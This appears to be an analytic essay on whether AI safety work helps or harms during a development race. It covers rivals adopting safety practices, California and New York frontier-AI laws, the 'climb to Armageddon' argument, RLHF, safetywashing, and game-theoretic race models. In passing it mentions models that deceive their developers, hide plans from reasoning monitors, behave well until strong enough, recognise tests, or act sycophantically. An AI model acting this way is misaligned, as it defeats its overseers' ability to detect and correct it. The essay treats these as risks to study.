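Mowshowitz has a different worry, that the recruiting signal may be exaggerated. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise whatever practice it is proud of. Other companies then overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. He thinks the effects are usually good, since a useful safeguard still helps when a rival adopts it for a mistaken reason, though the rival may pay less attention next time if it discovers the mistake.

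Mowshowitz mainly objects to Anthropic competing for the lead. He argues that it could set its example from second place or a tie for first, and that competing for the lead draws other companies into a race toward superintelligence as well as a race toward better practices. He also thinks that Anthropic's own safety practices, the "top" that others are meant to match, are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, a rival could copy everything Anthropic does and still launch a dangerous system.

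History supports his view that a company in second place can still influence its rivals. Anthropic's most widely copied practice dates from September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available and Anthropic was behind. It is harder to judge whether a race to the top will produce good enough safety practices, because that depends on how dangerous the next systems will be. But imitation alone can't make a rival safer than the company it imitates.

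### Company policies that become law

In 2023, Anthropic published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it released the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed.

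California made such frameworks compulsory two years later. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, in which the legislature declared that the major developers had already made publishing them "an industry best practice", but that some were not reporting enough. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. They can still change it, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material.

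Company practice seems to have made the law easier to pass, and it may also have kept the law modest. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and barred the release of models posing unreasonable risks. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report was the other main source for SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. According to the floor analysis in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that it was in line with companies' voluntary commitments and required little beyond what they were already doing. Brookings, a think tank, also observes that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow.

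A legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary commitment, but the duty under California's SB 53 is not very strong. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the duty. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

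New York followed California with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed an amended version in March 2026 that tracks the California law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nearly repeats California's wording about developers "taking due care". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act also calls for a framework from developers. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the company frameworks helped to shape all three sets of rules.

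Law is the only way to influence a leading developer that doesn't want to be safer, and it can work only where the government has some power over that developer. A Chinese developer with no business in California or New York has little reason to fear a fine from either state.

### When transfer works

Safety work can help the winner only if the method fits the winner's system, arrives in time and is not too burdensome to adopt, and the winner wants to use it. In the worked example, waiting beats launching only if the chance of meeting all four conditions is above 75%. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being met, the combined chance would be only about 66%, and waiting would be worth 0.39.

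Safety methods can move between companies more easily than they might, because every leading developer now builds large neural networks. Google could use probes because Gemini, like Claude, has activations to read. Methods applied around a finished model, such as screening its traffic, are the easiest to move. A method that changes how developers train a model from the start is much less useful to a rival whose model is nearly ready. Tests can also be hard to move, since a model may behave differently inside each company's product. Anthropic's researchers built an add-on for Petri, called Dish, that runs tests with a model's real instructions and the real software around it.

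The time that transfer takes varies a great deal:

| Practice | Where it began | Who took it up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on written principles | Anthropic, 2022 | Google, December 2023 | About a year |
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A few months |
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | California, September 2025 | Two years |
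| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | New York, in force January 2027 | Over three years |
| Probes that detect misuse | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, by January 2026 | A year or less |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026, in a weaker form | About two months |

Frontier developers are often only a few months apart, so most of these practices would come too late for a rival's next launch, although they could still improve later ones. For example, a rival two months behind won't have time to adopt a method that takes the developer three months to produce. This is a serious problem for the calculation that made waiting worth 0.42. The possibility that rivals will adopt a developer's safety methods is therefore a better argument for doing safety work early than for delaying a launch at the last minute.

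A developer can warn its rivals about a danger faster than it can pass on a safety method. If the final months of checking show that a common training technique makes models deceptive, the developer can tell its rivals the same day. But the rivals still have to believe the warning, and the evidence is often unclear. Anthropic had hoped that its findings about dangerous capabilities would persuade other companies and governments to act, and admits that this mostly didn't happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

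A careful developer can help most by making safety measures cheap and practical enough for its competitors to adopt. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that this is one of the best things a frontier company can do. Cutting the cost of jailbreak screening from 23.7% to about 1% is a good example. Karnofsky compared the approach to persuading food companies to buy cage-free eggs. A small protest was often enough to get a pledge, because the change helped the hens and cost the company little. He estimated adherence to those pledges at about 50%, maybe more, so the comparison also suggests that rivals will do only part of what they promise.

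Some safety measures are so expensive that one company adopting them first won't make them cheap for its rivals. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that protecting a model's parameters from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But developers do sometimes pay for safety. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have it use tools, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of computing power.

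The hardest condition to meet is that the winner wants the help. Karnofsky told Wiblin that too many companies in the race don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and he acknowledged that this gives him an interest in the argument. If he is right about those companies, the job market that Amodei relies on rewards speed as well as caution.

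A company that dismisses the risk of losing control of its AI may still want to stop customers from using it to commit crimes, since a scandal would hurt its business. That may be why the clearest case of a developer adopting a rival's safety work concerns misuse. This case is weaker evidence that a reckless developer that wins the race would adopt methods for detecting a model that deceives its own developer, especially if using them meant delaying a launch.

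Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund want other companies to make the same promise. They also worry that companies will copy each other in weakening safeguards. Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Anthropic gave them an excuse to weaken those frameworks in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

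## Can safety work done during a race make things worse?

Safety work might do harm beyond slowing a developer down. It could postpone an AI's failure until the AI is powerful enough to do far more damage. It could also make AI more useful and so speed up the race, or reassure people who ought to be worried.

### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, compare AI development to a climb to Armageddon. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. They think you shouldn't give it to her, because it won't prevent the fall but will help her get higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

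In the simplest version of the argument, we are sure that the AI will fail, that a later failure will be worse, and that safety work will make the failure come later. The three philosophers think a weaker version is enough. It has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we expect the world to be.
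3. **Comparison:** we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
4. **Common Decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

A "failure" here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the Hugging Face break-in doesn't count. The weaker version still treats a failure as certain, but allows that luck may affect how much harm it does. The climber might land on spikes or on pillows, and a more powerful AI might help people build better safeguards.

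Suppose an early failure would kill 100,000 people and a late one 10 million. Without safety work, the AI has a 70% chance of failing early and a 30% chance of failing late. Safety work changes those chances to 20% and 80%. Expected deaths rise from 3.07 million to 8.02 million, even though the work prevents most early failures.

If safety work can prevent failure altogether, Certain Failure is false. But with these numbers, the work lowers expected deaths only if it prevents failure altogether at least 62% of the time. At 50%, it would still leave about 4 million expected deaths, more than doing no safety work would.

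Cappelen and colleagues use the name Optimism for the view that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They give three reasons to doubt it:

- **Bottlenecking:** every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules or equipment.
- **The Perfection Barrier:** each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision.
- **Equilibrium Fluctuation:** even if AI gets better at safety as fast as it gets more dangerous, the balance will wobble, and one bad spell could be enough.

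These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain. A constant 1% monthly risk gives a 91% chance of failure within 20 years. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 8.3% every month, the chance of ever failing is only about 11%. The 8.3% comes from the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where a month of safety research at the usual level removes that share of every later hazard. The figure is fitted to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody knows the true rate. More capable AI would also bring new dangers, so the total risk would probably fall more slowly, or rise.

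A second reply, Mitigation, accepts that the AI will fail but tries to limit the damage, like a net under the climber. It challenges the premise Getting Worse, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also questions because greater capability may strengthen safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks and can make the date of failure less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in month 10 does 100 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in month 5 or month 15 does 125 on average, even though the average date is the same. But they concede that measures that both prevent falls and soften them, such as handles fixed to the rock, could be a great idea.

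The third reply, Holism, is to consider later failures as well as the first. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, because the town is now hit first, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues present Holism as a challenge to Comparison. The example works better as a challenge to Getting Worse, because it shows that a larger first attack doesn't have to mean a worse outcome overall.

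They reply that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself. For AI, then, a lot depends on whether an early failure would end development. Suppose that if it doesn't, developers carry on until the late failure happens too:

| Chance that an early failure ends development | Expected deaths without safety work | Expected deaths with safety work | How often the work must prevent all failure to be worthwhile |
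|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.07 million | 10.02 million | Never |
| 20% | 8.67 million | 9.62 million | 10% |
| 50% | 6.57 million | 9.02 million | 27% |
| 100% | 3.07 million | 8.02 million | 62% |

The original example is the bottom row. If early failures rarely stop anyone, safety work is worthwhile even with a modest chance of success.

A race makes the bottom row less likely, because one developer's accident would have to stop its rivals too. Withholding safety work from one developer does nothing to stop the others. The argument also doesn't apply to every safety measure. Comparison fails for a pause or halt in development, which is like telling the climber to come down. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked this measure, which is the one many people worried about AI most want.

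### Would an accident stop the race?

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a case in which safety work prevents a useful warning. A safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a few years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The philosophers suggest putting more effort into "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near miss to win a ban.

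Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. The people who profit from AI could describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, giving no warning. They add that it may be wrong to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. On that reading, their argument supports preparing for accidents but not skipping the work of preventing them.

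The Hugging Face break-in is a small test of whether early failures slow the race. New safety commitments followed, but OpenAI slowed down only for a while and has since released Astra. A deadly accident would probably get a stronger response than the break-in, which killed nobody. But the case for early failures in the climb argument is that they are mild, and mild failures are the least likely to stop a race.

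Developers may not learn much from small failures either. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies respond to strange behavior by retraining a model until the behavior is rare, without finding out what caused it. Its example is sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which was still a problem in August 2025, months after several highly publicized cases of harm.

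### When safety research makes AI more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research speeding up AI. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the early work, hoping to get models to do what people want.

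It also made the models much more appealing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-3. Human raters preferred an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred the RLHF-trained model's answers about 85% of the time. A company had good reason to use RLHF whatever it thought about safety. Later that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which was also trained with RLHF.

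Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. One commenter on the post replied that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Another thought that a different team at OpenAI would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good.

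If someone else was about to develop RLHF, the safety researchers who backed it early did little to speed up AI or make it safer, so there is less reason to blame or credit them. Christiano's more cautious conclusion is easier to accept. He argues that progress on RLHF doesn't automatically count as progress on alignment, and that researchers should choose work that addresses a real alignment problem.

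A method that speeds up a rival can do harm even if it also makes the rival safer. In the earlier example, with s₁ at 0.9, r at 0.2 and a 60% chance of losing the race, waiting gives a 0.48 chance of a good outcome. If the developer publishes a method that raises the rival's chance of winning to 70%, the chance of a good outcome from waiting falls to 0.41. The method would have to raise r from 0.2 to 0.3 to make up the loss.

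Safety and capability overlap more on some measures than on others. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the safety scores of dozens of models with their general ability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge and 0.81 for one of truthfulness, so developers could improve those scores just by building a more capable model. But it was −0.67 for sycophancy, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

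More recent results are also mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' general knowledge with their behavior. Knowledge predicted success at ordinary tasks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across an expanded group of 40. Its correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 in a similar expansion. The samples were too small to show that either correlation had really changed. Models with similar knowledge scores but different developers often differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

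These studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether a particular safety method makes a model more capable. To find out, researchers have to test a model before and after applying the method. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as the drop in general performance between the two tests, so a method that improves performance has a negative tax.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, found evidence that trade-offs between safety and usefulness vary with conditions, and it recommends measuring the two together instead of assuming that improving one reduces the other. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which tested the cultural knowledge of 26 models, found that alignment training made them refuse sensitive questions more often but didn't reduce the accuracy of the answers they did give. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text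 to a model's training data improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. So safety work doesn't have to speed up AI the way RLHF may have done.

Developers are more likely to adopt safety measures that require fewer sacrifices, but such measures can also speed up the race. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the more developers must give up for a safety measure, the more tempting it is to go without. Building only systems as weak as those of 2010 would be very safe, for example, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Every developer will adopt a method with a negative tax (one that brings a net gain), including those that use the gain to go faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to use the models at each level.

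### False reassurance

Wei Dai argued in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving "legible" safety problems, meaning those that leaders understand, can be harmful. Leaders are unlikely to allow a launch while a legible problem remains unsolved. Once researchers solve it, the launch goes ahead, which leaves less time to work on the problems that leaders don't understand.

Suppose a system has one visible flaw and one hidden flaw. Launching it with both carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and fixing the visible flaw cuts this to 20%. A year's delay would let researchers fix the visible flaw and halve the hidden risk, leaving 10%. If they fix the visible flaw now, regulators will allow the launch at 20%. Leaving the visible flaw unfixed for now is safer only if the chance that regulators would then block the launch, forcing the year's delay, is more than two-thirds.

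Several commenters on Dai's post doubted that leaders are so cautious. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". We can't infer from one contract how regulators would treat a far more dangerous system. But if leaders launch despite problems they can see, leaving those problems unsolved makes the launch more dangerous without delaying it.

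There is better evidence that safety results can mislead people. Wang and colleagues examined a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an AI agent's behavior are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing." They criticize Google DeepMind for reporting a bias test as a safety measure when its scores mostly track general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on its alignment tests could also have reassured people if Anthropic's researchers hadn't looked inside the model.

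It is harder to show that misleading results have changed what governments allow. California's SB 53 is weak evidence for the objection, because the state might have passed a stronger law, or no law at all, if companies had not already had voluntary frameworks.

Safety work can also make things worse when the reassurance it gives is accurate. *AI Survival Stories* argues that safe AI is not a stable state, because developers will keep making systems more powerful as long as they seem safe, and may accept slightly less control in return for a lot more power. A safety method that works perfectly on today's models could therefore encourage developers to build models on which it doesn't work.

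Dai prefers to make hidden problems visible, which can delay a launch rather than clear the way for one. In a follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai adds that decision-makers need to understand that there are probably serious problems they can't see. One reply, which Dai attributes to Christiano, is that researchers may still have to solve some visible problems first. Christiano saw RLHF on current models as practice for the harder task of aligning systems that people can't easily check.

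### Which safety work is likely to help?

Safety work is more likely to help if it would still work on much more powerful systems. A safeguard that fails just when an AI becomes very dangerous can make things worse by giving developers the confidence to reach that point. Adding more safeguards doesn't solve this if they share a weakness. For example, two monitors that both rely on a model's written reasoning will both miss a plan that the model never writes down.

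It also matters whether the work makes AI easier to sell and whether it can reveal a danger that people would otherwise miss. Some common kinds of safety work differ a lot on these points:

| Safety work | Does it make AI more capable or easier to sell? | Can it reveal a hidden danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Yes, a great deal | Rarely |
| Training away a visible fault | Often | No, and it may hide the cause |
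| Screening for jailbreaks | Somewhat, by making a release acceptable | Sometimes, when it catches a new kind of attack |
| Testing for deception or sabotage | Usually not much | Yes |
| Checking whether models recognize tests | Usually not much | Yes |

During a race, the work in the last two rows deserves more effort than a developer thinking only about its product would give it. The first three can still be worthwhile, particularly jailbreak screening, which protects people from systems that companies would probably release anyway.

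How a developer uses the results of its safety work can matter as much as the kind of work it does. If it publishes its tests for deception only when the model passes, the tests are little more than advertising. The same tests could slow the developer down if it says in advance which results would stop a launch and lets outsiders see the results.

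## What do mathematical models of a race predict about safety?

The calculations so far used fixed numbers for the rival's speed and care, but a real rival reacts to what the developer does. Game theory is the mathematics of such reactions. Its central idea is an equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

These models are useful for finding out which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they can't forecast how the current race will end. Nobody has raced to build very powerful AI before, so modelers have no past races to fit their models to and choose many of their numbers by judgment. Some models lead to opposite conclusions about the same question.

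### How a narrow lead reduces safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a very simple race that many later modelers have started from. Shulman had taken part in the 2008 exchange.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner then avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

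Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

- Overtaking gives it at most s − Δ.
- Conceding gives it (1 − e)s.

The trailing team concedes if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e.

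With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, but its payoff would then be about 0.2, the same as the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by conceding. At e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, because the follower gains nothing by conceding and would undercut any higher level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety.

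The more capable team wins in both cases, just as it would if neither team cut its precautions. The race only adds a 60% or 80% chance of disaster, which the leader accepts to keep the follower from overtaking.

The formula also gives a new reason to reduce the capability lost per unit of safety. Suppose a published method halves this loss for both teams. The follower then has to cut its safety by 0.4 to make up a lead of 0.2, so the leader can maintain twice as much safety. At e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, even if the follower produced the method.

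### What happens when teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. The following table applies their formulas to a range from 0 to 2, so capability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If they know only their own | If they know everyone's |
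|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when teams are more hostile to each other, when there are more of them, and when they know more about where they stand in the race. The last result surprised the three researchers. A team that doesn't know its position has to pick one safety level for every position it might be in. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks.

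Knowing nobody's capability is never more dangerous than the other two situations, but the other patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if the teams know everyone's capability and 78% if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

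The model assumes that every team judges the danger accurately, so its disasters result only from risks that teams knowingly take. Real developers may overrate the safety of their own systems, which would make the race more dangerous than the model predicts. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once, so teams can't adjust to each other during the race.

### Sharing the winnings

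A developer that will share in a rival's success has less reason to take risks to win. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies promise to give away much of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors.

The winner keeps a fraction 1 − τ of its profits and gives the fraction τ to good causes. Companies may value those donations less than profits of their own. Bova and his co-authors measure this with a second number, d, which is 0 if a company values the donations as highly as its own winnings and 1 if they are worth nothing to it. A safe win is then worth 1 − τd to the winner and (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) to a loser. The gap between these payoffs, as a fraction of the winner's, is the new effective enmity:

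e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

We can apply this to the earlier case in which the lead was 0.2 and e was 1, taking d to be 0.4:

| Share of profits pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 87% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The leader does better by pledging 87% of its profits than by keeping them all, because without the pledge it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Bova and colleagues also find that, in general, companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead.

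The clause does nothing if d is 1, because each company then competes for whatever it can keep. It may also have little effect on a company that fears a rival's power more than it envies the rival's profits. Amodei's worry about authoritarian governments, for example, is about power, so sharing money wouldn't remove it. In principle companies could share control instead, but control is harder to divide and hand over than money.

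Companies also have to believe the promise. Bova and his co-authors suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company commits alone. A more serious problem, which O'Keefe and colleagues raised and Bova and his co-authors acknowledge, is that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

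### When regulation helps or hinders

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes many rounds. Developers share a small profit in each round and compete for a large prize at the end. Safe developers give up some earnings in every round and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers give up nothing and move v times as fast, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. If an inspector catches them in a round, they earn nothing for that round. Some developers start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to whichever strategy is earning more.

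When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the profits along the way. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of a setback. Ignoring the small profits and costs, these are a developer's average earnings per round, as a fraction of what a safe developer would earn by winning alone:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 0.50 | 0 |
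| Unsafe developer earns | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each earns 0.30, compared with 0.50 if both are safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so regulation that makes both act safely leaves both better off.

Developers as a group do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/v, or 33% in this example. But safe behavior spreads by imitation only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between these two figures. Above 78% it is unnecessary, because developers become safe without it. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that it does harm, because everyone earns more by moving fast and accepting the occasional setback. With more developers in the race, regulation helps over a wider range of risks, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win.

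In a very long race, the profits in each round matter more than the distant prize, and safe developers usually do well. Developers in such a race may be too cautious when the risk is low, and Han and his co-authors conclude that less monitoring can then leave them better off.

The model's results depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that a safe developer gets none of the prize when its unsafe rival has a setback. If it could win the prize in that case, safe behavior would spread once the risk passed about 54%, so there would be less need for regulation. The second is that harm to the public doesn't count. Han and his co-authors measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, and the setback falls on the unsafe developer or, in another version, on everyone in the race. Their argument against regulating low-risk races therefore makes sense for a product that might fail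 and cost its maker money, but not for an AI that might kill people outside the race.

### When two firms can slow down on their own

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google watch one another and can change their plans within months. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in institutions, rises at a constant rate g, which is lower than either firm's top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

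A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard from racing is lower than this increase, both firms profit from taking the risk, and pacing can't last.

If the hazard is higher, both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm whose rival will race regardless loses (1 − g)α in growth by slowing down, because its own capability falls behind while its rival's keeps rising. When the hazard is between the two figures, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but endless racing isn't, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

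In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard, averaged to account for its rise during the race, is 0.9. With a discount rate of 3, a firm's future profits are worth 0.400 times its current rate of profit if both firms pace and 0.345 times if both race. A leading firm that slows down until its racing rival catches up, and then races again, gets only 0.340 times. Each firm would prefer both to slow down, but neither wants to slow down unless the other does.

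If safety research raises g from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. Faster progress on safety reduces what the firms give up by pacing, so it can help end a race as well as make the winner safer. But the safety threshold in this model rises on its own and protects both firms equally, so we can't use the model to predict whether a firm would pay for the research or share the results.

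Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a firm could break an agreement and build a lead before its rival noticed. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, pacing fails if a firm can hide its progress long enough to gain a lead that raises its profits by about 36%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress sooner.

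This seems to contradict the finding that more information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models let developers do different things with the information. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond, so each knows that the other would punish it for speeding up. An evaluator's report on a rival's progress may provide both kinds of information. It could reassure a developer that the rival is keeping to an agreement, or alarm it by showing that the rival is almost level.

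Fudenberg and Koh found that even information about behavior can backfire. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using what already exists. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If they learn of a stop very slowly, both race until disaster in some equilibria. When firms have little trust that their rival will ever stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Much quicker detection makes stopping first worthwhile again.

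### Are more competitors more dangerous?

The economist Mattias Polborn has reached different conclusions in two papers about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two rivals can be the worst case and that extra competitors make everyone less reckless. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous.

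In Polborn's own model, every player develops a version of the technology, and the least restrained version determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. Players with fewer restraints have stronger products and are more likely to win a prize. With many players, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so each player gains less by loosening its restraints.

This works only if players fear catastrophe more than they want to win. If π is the value of the prize relative to what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and N is the number of players, Polborn's condition for a stable level of restraint implies that the pressure to loosen it is proportional to (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)). At π = 0.1, this pressure is about a third lower with five players than with two. At π = 10, it is 28% higher with five. At π = 1, it is the same with two players as with three. A developer that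 considers the prize worth more than its losses in a catastrophe would therefore behave worse in a more crowded race.

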